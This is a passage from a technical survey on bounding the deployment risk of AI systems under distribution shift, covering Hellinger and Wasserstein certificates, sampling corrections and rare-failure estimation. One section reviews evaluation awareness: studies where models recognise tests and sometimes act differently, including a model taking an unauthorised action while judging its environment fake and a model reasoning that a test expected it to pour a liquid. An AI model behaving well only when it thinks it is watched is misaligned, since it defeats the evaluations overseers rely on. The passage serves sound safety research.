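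The history also depends on the time window. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates within a release was larger than the median change between adjacent releases, although the largest changes occurred between releases. They had sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal patterns, but later concluded that using the most recent traffic might have given better predictions.

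Past shifts provide little information about an unprecedented one. Even if the next shift comes from the same process as the three a developer has measured, it has a one in four chance of being the largest of the four. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would need 99 past shifts, and the process would have to stay the same throughout.

### Tuning on held-out data

Another option is to withhold part of the data and choose the ε that works best on it, as Chen and colleagues did for their comment classifier. For house prices, they divided the training region into geographic blocks and repeatedly trained on some blocks and validated on the others. They describe the result as a robustness budget, meaning a chosen amount of protection.

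Choosing ε with held-out groups is sensible for training a predictor, because too much protection visibly lowers accuracy. It works less well for a safety claim. If a rare failure occurs in none of the held-out groups, ε = 0 will look as good as any other value. The groups also come from data already collected, so differences between them can represent a move from inland to coastal California but not the arrival of a kind of house missing from the data.

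### Expert judgement

An expert can set ε from knowledge that no data set contains, such as a plan to sell the product in a new country. Chen and colleagues explain that in imprecise probability, ε can also mean the probability that a source of information is unreliable. An expert who is 99% sure that the tests represent deployment would then set ε to 0.01.

This reading gives the same formula for the expected cost but describes a different risk. If 1% of inputs are arbitrary, the system might fail on 1% of inputs every day. If there is a 1% chance that the tests are worthless, the system will most likely work as tested but might fail on every input. An operator who can shut the system down after the first failure would much prefer the second risk.

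Expert judgement is imprecise. An expert may have good reasons to put ε at 1% instead of 10%, but the running example requires distinguishing one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. Few people have enough experience with events that rare to check their judgement against outcomes. The break-even level makes the task easier, since the expert only has to judge whether ε is likely to be above it. For a tolerance of 2 and a general-purpose product, ε will probably be above it.

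### When inputs respond to the system

A fixed ε is suitable for weather, because fog does not become more common when a car handles it badly. But users may search for inputs that make a system fail, and then ε depends on the system's failures. Suppose someone finds a message that makes the first payment agent send money to the wrong account, and posts it online. If one request in a thousand soon contains a copy, the tail term is 1,000, whatever ε was at release. Attackers also have more reason to look for failures that cost more, so raising M tends to raise ε while lowering the break-even level.

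An operator can limit how many requests each account sends, which caps the share of requests that comes from one attacker. If many accounts copy the attack, their combined share can exceed that cap.

The system's own actions can also take it outside the tested conditions. Williams and colleagues note that a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, many of which depend on files or services that the agent has changed. Suppose each call has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a situation unlike any in the tests. Over 300 calls, the chance of reaching one is about 3%, and the agent's later changes may then take it even further from the tested conditions. A new version of the agent may take different steps, so an ε measured on the old version may not apply to the new one.

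The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model from the AI company Anthropic, lists long sessions among the possible blind spots of its behavioural tests. It notes that a model may be talked into harmful actions only after many turns, and that summarising earlier parts of a session to save space can change how the model acts. It also lists work with other AI agents, languages other than English, and tasks that the model can complete only by breaking out of the test environment.

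Finally, people put a system to new uses over time. A developer who improves a model expects people to give it work that the previous model could not do, and earlier conversations contain few examples of that work. Williams and colleagues obtained good forecasts across several GPT-5 releases, but warn against treating them as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate if model capabilities suddenly expanded. An ε that was right for the first month may be too small a year later, even if nobody attacks the system.

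### When a system can tell tests from deployment

If a system can recognise tests, test inputs must differ from deployment inputs in some way it can detect. Suppose a detector labels a fraction *a* of test inputs and a fraction *b* of deployment inputs as tests. The total variation distance between P and Q is then at least *a* − *b*. If the detector is always right, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the distance is 1. The smallest valid ε is also 1, and the contamination bound equals the supremum of the cost. A bound with ε = 0.01 then does not limit the expected cost in deployment, because Q is outside its ambiguity set.

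The detector used by Williams and colleagues came close to this. It flagged at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations and 5.38% of real conversations. Ignoring sampling error, the total variation distance is therefore at least 0.935 and ε is at least 0.946, which gives a bound of about 946,000 in the running example. The detector relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it flagged came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

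Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from public records of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript and chose the questions that worked best for that model. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three closed-source families.

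An AUROC also implies a minimum distance. If the total variation distance is t, no detector's AUROC can exceed 1 − (1−t)²/2. Rearranging gives

t ≥ 1 − √(2 · (1 − AUROC))

so the scores imply distances of at least 0.31 and 0.53. Li and colleagues also report that an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, from 2025, found values of up to 0.95 for agents, which implies at least 0.68. All of these figures apply to particular collections of transcripts. Li and colleagues caution that their public deployment data probably do not match any one company's traffic.

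Models mention tests unprompted much less often than they can identify them when asked. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which the model acted and received feedback. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

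If a model does not say that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it has not recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open-weight models, and in all six the classifiers separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had already found such internal differences in models not explicitly trained to make the distinction.

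### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A system may behave no worse in deployment even when the distance between P and Q is large. If its cost never depends on the signs that reveal a test, the evaluator can ignore those signs and compare only the rest of the input, where the distance may be much smaller. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether recognising a test changes what the system does.

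Several experiments show that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress talk of being tested, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often models acted covertly. These results are stronger evidence than correlations because the researchers changed the awareness while keeping the task the same.

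Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which saying "this is a test" had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim should specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

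The results of *SayDo* suggest that suspicion could make unsafe actions either less or more likely, though it found no systematic influence on outcomes overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it showed suspicion and 39% of the others, and two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they showed suspicion. This might be because suspicion makes a model careful, or because the more obviously dangerous tasks both arouse suspicion and prompt a refusal. But in one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, guessed that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

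Anthropic found a similar mixture when it translated the internal activations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 into text. In some transcripts the model represented the situation as a test, never mentioned this, and behaved well. In others it took an unauthorised action while representing the environment as fake. Recognising a test could therefore make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic.

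In the running example, an evaluator could tolerate a moderate average effect. If the system suspected a test in a fifth of test episodes, and suspicion lowered its rate of unsafe behaviour from 39% to 24%, the test would measure a rate of 36%, compared with 39% in deployment. A system that behaves well on every input it recognises as a test, but fails on some others, is a more serious problem because its test record would show no failures. Deliberate deception of this kind is one reason to estimate very small failure probabilities. A weak average effect in today's models does not rule out such behaviour in a particular system.

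Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions when test recognition was common. Anthropic withheld full results for three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5's output often included statements that it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who would not issue an alignment assessment of another model for a similar reason.

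### Tests built from deployment data

One remedy is to make P more like Q. Williams and colleagues simulated deployment by having a new model continue real conversations, and three measures of evaluation awareness all came within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. For the detection rate, 2.6 times the production value is 14%, so the rates in simulated and real conversations differed by at most about 9 percentage points, compared with more than 93 for traditional tests.

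Simulation also produced better forecasts than tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, while those tests did so 54% of the time. Compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, simulation did better in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

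Coding agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and services that may no longer exist. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then gave a detector a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. The detector classified the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the additional information, the figure was 11.6%.

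Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried a similar approach at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They summarised coding tasks that institute staff had given to Claude, recreated them in a simulated environment, and asked Claude models to identify the simulated session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

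This is a large improvement in realism, but it does not show that ε is small. The AUROC formula also applies to paired comparisons, and an accuracy of 62% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.13. Accuracy near 50% would show only that this detector cannot find a difference. Even for differences it can detect, ruling out one of one in a million at two standard errors would take about a trillion comparisons.

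Souly and colleagues also used this realistic environment for the most important tests, which gave models a chance to sabotage safety research. The models could still distinguish these tests from ordinary use, often because the stakes were unusually high. They found no sabotage, but acknowledge that a model might wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. They separate awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment, which better simulation can reduce, from awareness that comes from the task. The second kind may be unavoidable when developers test a model on dangerous work that it does not yet do in deployment. If the model later does that work, the real tasks may also look like tests.

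## Bounds computed for trained models

The formula for each ambiguity set's bound depends on properties of the test distribution that nobody knows exactly, such as the mean and variance of the cost. To compute the bound for a particular model, an evaluator who has chosen a set estimates these properties from recorded costs, adds a margin for sampling error and chooses a radius.

Until a few years ago, these bounds could be computed only for small or simple models, because most methods used Wasserstein sets and needed proof of how smoothly the model's cost varies. None of the earlier methods listed in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) had handled a dataset larger than MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The paper's own method uses Hellinger distance and requires only that the cost have a known maximum, so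 it works for a network of any size.

### The Hellinger bound term by term

Write μ for the expected test cost, V for the variance of the cost under P, M for the largest possible cost and ρ for the Hellinger radius. To shorten the formula, let s = ρ²(2−ρ²). Weber and colleagues prove that every Q within distance ρ of P satisfies

C(Q) ≤ μ + 2 · √(s(1−s)) · √V + s · (M − μ − V/(M−μ))

The second term grows with the spread of the test costs, because Q can make the higher-cost test inputs more frequent. The third term contains the maximum cost and accounts for inputs that P may never produce. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, the three terms are 1, about 279 and about 19,900. They sum to 20,180, which is the exact worst case for that radius.

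Another calculation by Weber and colleagues shows that s is the share of entirely new inputs that the radius ρ allows. If Q mixes P with a share ε of inputs that P cannot produce, the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q is 1 − √(1−ε). Setting this equal to ρ² gives ε = ρ²(2−ρ²), which is s. A radius of 0.1 allows a share of 1.99%, and a share of 1% needs a radius of about 0.071.

If the mean and variance of the cost are both zero, the first two terms vanish and the bound becomes

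ρ²(2−ρ²) · M

This is the contamination bound for a flawless test record, with s in place of ε. For ρ = 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1,000,000, the bound is 19,900.

The proof represents each distribution as a vector of the square roots of its probabilities, which has length 1 because the probabilities sum to 1. The inner product of the vectors for P and Q is one minus their squared Hellinger distance. Weber and colleagues add a third vector, made by multiplying each entry of P's vector by M − c(x). The matrix of inner products among the three vectors cannot have a negative determinant, which limits how far the average of M − c(x) can fall under Q and therefore how far the expected cost can rise.

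For a cost that is either 0 or 1, such as a classification error, the bound is sin²(α+β). Here sin²(α) is the test error rate e, and β is the angle between the vectors for P and Q at the edge of the set, so cos(β) = 1−ρ². The bound reaches 1 when α+β = 90 degrees, which happens at ρ² = 1 − √e.

The general formula has a similar limit. It applies only while

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/√(1 + (M−μ)²/V)

and at the largest permitted radius it equals M exactly. In the running example this radius is about 0.9995, so the bound is below the maximum cost at almost every radius, although it is already 20,180 times the test cost at ρ = 0.1.

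### Allowing for sampling error

An evaluator might be tempted to centre the ambiguity set on the recorded inputs and use their mean and variance directly. But any continuous distribution has a Hellinger distance of 1 from a finite list of inputs, so such a set would leave out nearly every realistic deployment. Weber and colleagues therefore centre the set on P and look for upper limits on its mean and standard deviation. For n independent test inputs with costs between 0 and M, the following limits both hold with probability at least 1−δ:

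μ ≤ average recorded cost + M · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

√V ≤ sample standard deviation + M · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / (n−1))

Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the mean, and a result by Maurer and Pontil gives one on the variance. The Hellinger bound increases with both the mean and the variance within its permitted range of radii, so the evaluator can insert the two upper limits and get a valid certificate.

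Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 test inputs, and the evaluator wants 99% confidence. The observed error rate of 5% is corrected to an upper limit of 6.6%, and the standard deviation from 0.218 to 0.251. At ρ = 0.1, the three terms contribute 6.6, 7.0 and 1.7 percentage points, so the bound is 15.3%. Without the corrections it would be 12.9%. With the corrections and the same observed error rate on 2,000 test inputs, it would be 18.4%.

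Weber and colleagues give a finite-sample formula in their main text that omits the correction to the leading mean. At ρ = 0 it would give the test average, which cannot be a 99% upper limit. Their appendix states the correction properly, and the figures above include it. They say their experiments use the main-text formula. If their code also omits the correction, their certificates are too low by about 3.6 percentage points for a test of 2,000 inputs and 1.6 for 10,000.

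These corrections are proportional to the maximum cost, which makes them a poor choice for rare catastrophes. After a million tests without a failure, the running example's 95% upper limits are 1,358 for the mean and 2,716 for the standard deviation, and the bound at ρ = 0.1 is about 21,990. Using the direct limit of three failures in a million instead gives about 20,390. Weber and colleagues suggest future work on inequalities that work better at low variance, but no such improvement can take the bound below 19,900.

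### Image and text classifiers

Weber and colleagues computed 99% certificates for EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet (1,000 object classes), DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa on 10,000 examples from the language dataset SNLI. They bounded the classification error and the Jensen–Shannon loss, a smoother measure that also depends on the predicted probabilities. They describe the ImageNet certificate as the first of its kind to be non-vacuous, meaning below the largest possible loss.

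The published certificates are curves over a range of radii. The next table gives the values of their formula for classification error, before any allowance for sampling error.

| Test error | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | Radius at which the bound is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 17.2% | 43.8% | 1 |
| 1% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% | 53.7% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 12.9% | 23.8% | 36.9% | 66.0% | 0.88 |
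| 15% | 26.4% | 39.7% | 54.0% | 81.1% | 0.78 |

A bound can be useless well before it reaches 100%. With two equally common classes, random guessing has an error rate of 50%. The bound reaches that level at a radius of 0.39 if the test error is 5%, and at 0.27 if it is 15%.

Weber and colleagues compared the certificates with real errors under 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for CIFAR-10 and Yelp, including some with classes missing from the original data. The certificates were valid but clearly higher than the observed errors, partly because random changes seldom produce the worst case and partly because a Hellinger set also contains every other kind of shift of the same size.

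For example, suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate on ten equally common classes. If an eleventh, unseen class makes up 10% of deployment inputs, the Hellinger distance is 0.227 and the bound on the error rate is 27.1%. Even if the classifier gets every image of the new class wrong, its error rate is only 14.5%. Removing one of the ten original classes instead gives the same distance and bound, but the error rate then cannot exceed 5.6%.

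In another experiment, the bound was close to the actual error. Weber and colleagues trained a classifier on images showing the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, then swapped the colours in the shifted images. The classifier learned to rely on colour, so it was perfect on the training distribution and failed after the swap. If a share ε of the deployment images have swapped colours and the classifier gets all of them wrong, its error rate is ε, which equals the bound. Here the worst R is an ordinary dataset, and the test results from before the shift show no sign of the problem.

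Weber and colleagues also compared their method with two Wasserstein certificates on small networks and simulated data, where they could convert between the Hellinger and Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, and one soon became vacuous as the shift increased. The Hellinger certificate hardly depended on the network's size, since its formula uses only the mean, variance and maximum of the cost.

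This advantage may not carry over to small changes in high-dimensional inputs. In their simulation, the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and shifting them all by a distance t gives a Hellinger distance of √(1 − e^(−t²/8)). If each input has 10,000 measurements, shifting each measurement by only 0.02 gives t = 2 and a Hellinger distance of 0.63. At that radius the bound for a perfect classifier is 63%, although a change this small might not affect any of its answers.

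Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is still largely an open problem. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid choosing a radius by using unlabelled deployment inputs. Their bound depends on a condition that nobody can check without labels, though they report that it nearly always held in practice. The bound also requires inputs from the deployment itself, so nobody can compute it before deployment begins.

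### Shifts that a language model cannot see

*C-RAG* (2024) extended Hellinger certificates to language models that retrieve documents before answering. The bound on the risk of a bad output rose linearly with the radius ρ and stayed non-trivial up to ρ = 0.2. The experiments reweighted existing samples, so they tested the bound against changes in the mix of familiar inputs but not against new inputs.

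An evaluator can also try to correct for a shift by comparing numerical representations of test and deployment texts. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows how this can fail. Some of the shift may be in facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, or in details that a human reader could notice but the model's representation loses.

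These bounds assume that the evaluator has graded examples from the test distribution P and ungraded ones from the deployment distribution Q. A standard correction reweights the graded examples by an estimated density ratio and combines the result with a prediction of the cost on the ungraded ones. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it works if either the density ratio or the prediction is right. However, if both are estimated from the same incomplete representation, both can be wrong in related ways.

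The remaining error is the average of a product. One factor is the part of the cost that hidden variables would predict but the representation does not, and the other is the part of the density ratio that the representation misses. Such an average is at most the root-mean-square size of each factor multiplied together and then by their correlation. This gives

worst-case expected cost = adjusted estimate + K · σ · ν

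Here σ is the root-mean-square error in predicting the cost from the representation, and ν is the root-mean-square density ratio that the representation reveals. K combines the correlation and the strength of the hidden variables, both in predicting the cost and in distinguishing P from Q. The evaluator can estimate σ and ν but has to choose K.

If the adjusted error rate is 10%, σ is 0.3 and ν is 1.1, a K of 0.06 raises the bound to about 12%, and a K of 0.8 raises it to about 36%. The bound reaches 100% when K is about 2.7. The value of K at which the bound becomes uninformative varies between models because it depends on σ, ν and the maximum cost.

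Lin and colleagues also assume overlap, which means that the density ratio is finite for every input, including its hidden variables. Any input that can occur in deployment must therefore have some probability under P. This excludes the Chinese traffic sign and, as with a chi-squared set, any failure that cannot occur under P. If a system never fails on P, its cost there is always zero, so the adjusted estimate and σ are both zero and the bound is zero for every K. The hidden variables in this framework are properties that the model cannot observe, but they belong to inputs that P can produce.

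In their first experiment, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and MATH, a set of high school competition problems they expected the model to have seen in training. The shifted problems were altered versions of these from MATH-Perturb. Its simple version changes surface details such as the numbers, and its hard version changes the logic needed to solve the problem. The standard correction overestimated performance on both versions, especially the hard one. Raising K made the bound match the true performance, but they needed the correct answers to the shifted problems to find the right value of K.

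Without those answers, they suggest hiding some known features, measuring the effect and using it as a guide to K. This benchmark is reasonable if the unknown variables are no stronger than the features the evaluator hid.

GPT-4.1 was also compared with older models and word lists as a tool for estimating the shift. On the hard problems, GPT-4.1 required the smallest range of K, largely because its estimates reflected how different these problems were from the originals. Most of the other tools gave values of ν² close to 1, the value for two identical distributions, so they did not detect the change in logic. The smaller range for GPT-4.1 is partly a matter of arithmetic, since a larger ν requires a smaller K to cover the same gap.

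The remaining experiments trained small predictors to minimise the worst-case formula. For Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues created the labels from ten known text features and hid some of them at random in 100 trials. The advantage over the standard correction grew with the strength of the hidden features. They then tried 11 values of K on each of two real datasets. In EmoBank, readers rate how positive a sentence sounds, and the shift is in what the writers intended. The gain there was greatest at a K of about 0.8. For hate speech detection, with training comments from Reddit and test comments from Gab, the best value was about 0.06. Larger values eventually made the predictors worse on both datasets. The difference between the two best values suggests that an evaluator cannot reuse a value of K from another task.

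### Controllers and decisions learned from finite data

The sampling corrections above assume that the developers finished the model before the evaluator drew the test inputs. If the same data also guide the choice of model, the average recorded cost tends to be too low. PAC-Bayesian bounds account for this. The designer starts with a prior distribution over possible models and uses the data to choose a new distribution, called the posterior. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two, and it applies to the expected cost averaged over models drawn from the posterior.

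Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, add a Wasserstein shift to such a bound. Their models are controllers, which steer a physical system in the presence of random disturbances. With probability at least 1−δ, the worst-case expected cost within a Wasserstein distance r is at most

average training cost + r · L + √(2 · w² · (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (n−1))

with the average cost, L and w² all averaged over the posterior. L is the Lipschitz constant of the cost. The number w limits how widely the cost varies under the training distribution, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation w. The cost needs no maximum, so no radius makes the bound trivial. It rises by L for each unit of distance.

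For a linear system with known dynamics, the designer can compute L, the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar argument for learned predictors, with a sensitivity constant obtained from the model's parameters or from a verification procedure. Structural evidence of this kind can rule out a nearby failure without testing for it.

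Herceg and Antunes tested the robust bound in a simulation where a controller steers an object's position and speed over ten time steps. The cost combined control effort with deviations in position and speed. Each disturbance trajectory had 22 components, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its typical length was about 0.094. The Wasserstein radius was 0.08, and they shifted the average disturbance by an amount within that radius. The ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound, at 95% confidence, fell below the actual average cost at every sample size, while the robust bound stayed above it. The controllers trained with the robust bound also had lower costs after the shift.

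In this simulation, w is 0.02 · L for any one controller. With 1,000 training trajectories and a KL divergence of, say, 10, the sampling term for a posterior concentrated near one controller is about 0.004 · L, and the shift term is 0.08 · L. More training data would reduce only the sampling term.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess cost, or how much more a learned decision costs in deployment than the best decision there. They assume that inputs lie in a bounded region and that the cost has a maximum and a Lipschitz constant L. For ordinary learning, the excess cost is at most L times the Wasserstein distance between P and Q, plus the difference between the lowest achievable costs under P and Q, plus a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

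A decision with a small excess cost can still be unsafe, because even the best decision in a harsh environment may have a high cost. Adding the lowest achievable cost under Q to both sides of the inequality cancels that term on the right and bounds the total cost by the lowest achievable cost under P, plus L times the distance, plus the sampling error. This bound is uninformative once L times the distance exceeds the maximum cost.

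Li and colleagues compare two ways to reduce the effect of the shift. Distributionally robust optimisation subtracts the radius from the distance that counts, but adds a penalty for planning against the worst case. Robust satisficing accepts a somewhat higher cost on the training data so that the cost rises more slowly with distance. In one of their examples, the cost is |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in training. The ordinary choice, x = 1, gives a cost of 0 in training and 2 if z becomes 3. A satisficing choice of x = 0.4 gives a cost of 0.6 in training and 0.2 after that shift.

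Their experiments simulate stock decisions, not neural networks. In one, ten stores order goods before demand is known and can later transfer stock or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand then rises by a shift of size 4, in a direction the planner knows. When the planner greatly underestimated the shift, satisficing cost less than distributionally robust optimisation. When the planner overestimated it and early orders cost only 5 per unit, distributionally robust optimisation ordered far too much and did worse than ordinary learning. Overstating the radius keeps a bound valid but can lead to a worse decision.

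### Whether the bound concerns accuracy or harm

These results bound classification errors, the quality of answers, control costs and stock costs, but none bounds the harm that a deployed system causes. Some of the same formulas could take a harm score, but this would require knowing the score's maximum or its Lipschitz constant, and both are harder to establish for harm than for a classification error.

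Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, do bound a measure of harm. A second model, called a guardrail, scores each output of a language model between 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. From a calibration sample, Kang and colleagues compute an upper limit on the risk. If 1,000 calibration outputs all scored 0, for example, the 95% limit would be about 0.3%. Their certificate has no term for a change of distribution, and any harm that the guardrail misses counts as zero. Putting the 0.3% into the Hellinger formula raises the limit to about 3.8% at ρ = 0.1, of which 2 percentage points come from entirely new inputs. (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also concerns harmful outputs, but for one prompt at a time.)

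| Result | What it bounds | Shifts covered | When the bound becomes uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | Classification error and similar losses | Any shift within a Hellinger radius, including new inputs | At ρ² = 1 − √e for a test error rate e |
| *C-RAG* | Risk of a bad generated answer | Shifts within a Hellinger radius | Non-trivial up to ρ = 0.2 in the experiments |
| Lin and colleagues | Loss on a language task | Visible and hidden changes among inputs that P can produce | When K · σ · ν reaches the maximum loss minus the adjusted estimate |
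| Herceg and Antunes | Control cost | Shifts within a Wasserstein radius | At no fixed radius, since the cost has no maximum |
| Li and colleagues | Excess cost of a decision | Shifts at a given Wasserstein distance | When L times the distance exceeds the maximum cost |
| Kang and colleagues | Harm as scored by a guardrail | None | No guarantee after any shift |

A certificate without a term for distribution shift can fail on new data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a method that uses a calibration sample to keep a language model's average risk below a target. When the researchers calibrated the method on one dataset and applied it to another, the risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A version that adapts during use brought the long-run risk towards the target only by declining to answer more often.

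Recomputing the certificate is another option. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that grade other models' outputs, and one of its non-vacuous certificates is for a dataset of jailbreak attempts, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The evaluator needs a new certificate if the prompts, the model that generates the outputs or that model's settings change. If the judge stays the same, computing the new certificate takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution, which the evaluator can collect only once such inputs exist.

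## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A bound on the expected cost in deployment usually starts from the failure rate under the test distribution P. This rate should be tiny for the most dangerous failures, and ordinary testing needs many samples to measure a tiny rate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates from fewer samples, in some cases without seeing a failure.

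### Tests without a failure

A system that fails on a fraction p of test inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1−p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Claiming that p is at most one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, and the same claim takes about 4.6 million tests.

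*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that gives both a lower and an upper limit on the failure probability. Each limit gets half of the 5% chance of error, so the upper limit after n tests with no failures is about 3.7/n. An evaluator who only wants an upper limit can give it the full 5% and use 3/n.

A system that only just meets the standard will probably not pass. The running example fails on exactly one test input in a million, so it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million tests. To pass with 90% probability, a system needs a failure rate below about one in 28 million. An evaluator who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7 million tests. If the developers repair the system after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier tests were run on a different system.

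### Why tiny probabilities matter

Let q be the failure rate in deployment, and suppose that no failing input is more than κ times as likely in deployment as in testing. Then

q = Σ Q(x) ≤ κ · Σ P(x) = κ · p

where both sums run over the failing inputs only. Harmless inputs can have any density ratio without affecting the result. The next table shows what it takes to keep the deployment failure rate at or below one in a million.

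| Largest density ratio κ | Test failure rate required | Tests without a failure (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | 30 trillion |

The last row is the density ratio of an input that has a probability of one in a billion in testing but makes up 1% of deployment inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton (2025) gives this kind of increase in probability as the main reason to care about probabilities too small to estimate by sampling.

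Scale is another reason. Over N independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1−q)^N

A product with a failure rate of one in a million and a million uses a day fails once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%. To keep the chance of any failure over N uses at 5% or less, the failure rate q can be at most about 0.051/N. Showing this by testing alone takes about 58 · N tests without a failure, even if the distribution never changes. For a million uses a day over a year, that is about 21 billion tests. If the density ratio on failing inputs can reach κ, the required number of tests is κ times larger.

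(In practice uses are not independent. If many users send copies of one bad request, failures come in clusters. The average number of failures stays the same, but days without any become more common.)

### Importance sampling

An evaluator who has some idea where the failures are can test those inputs more often and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. The evaluator draws inputs from a different distribution G and gives each failure a weight of P(x)/G(x). The average weight, counting zero for every input that passes, has expected value p, because

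Σ G(x) · [P(x)/G(x)] · fail(x) = Σ P(x) · fail(x) = p

where fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. G has to give some probability to every failing input that P can produce.

Suppose a driverless car fails on one test input in a million, and that all its failures happen in heavy snow. Snow makes up one test input in 10,000, and the car fails on 1% of snowy inputs. The evaluator draws half of the inputs from snow and half from other conditions. Each snowy input then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and every other input a weight of about 2. Out of 10,000 inputs, about 5,000 are snowy and about 50 of these produce failures, so the estimate is

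50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001

The number of failures varies by about 7 from one sample to the next, so the typical error is 14%. Ordinary sampling would need 50 million inputs for the same accuracy.

Suppose the car also fails whenever it meets a certain road sign, which appears in one test input in a million and never in snow. The true failure rate is then two in a million. The sample of 10,000 has only about a 0.5% chance of including the sign. The other 99.5% of the time, the evaluator still reports about one in a million, half the true rate. When the sign does appear, its weight of 2 raises the estimate by 200 in a million, which makes the estimate correct on average over repeated samples.

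An importance sample with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the system had passed all 10,000 tests, its failure rate under G would be at most about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Inputs outside snow are twice as likely under P as under G, so the limit on the probability of a failure there under P is about 6 in 10,000, twice what 10,000 ordinary tests would have given. Importance sampling saves effort in measuring failures that the evaluator knows how to look for, but not in ruling out others.

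### Rare replies to a single prompt

A language model that samples its replies can answer the same prompt harmlessly a thousand times and harmfully once. The cost of a single reply is therefore a poor estimate of c(x), the average cost over replies to the prompt x.

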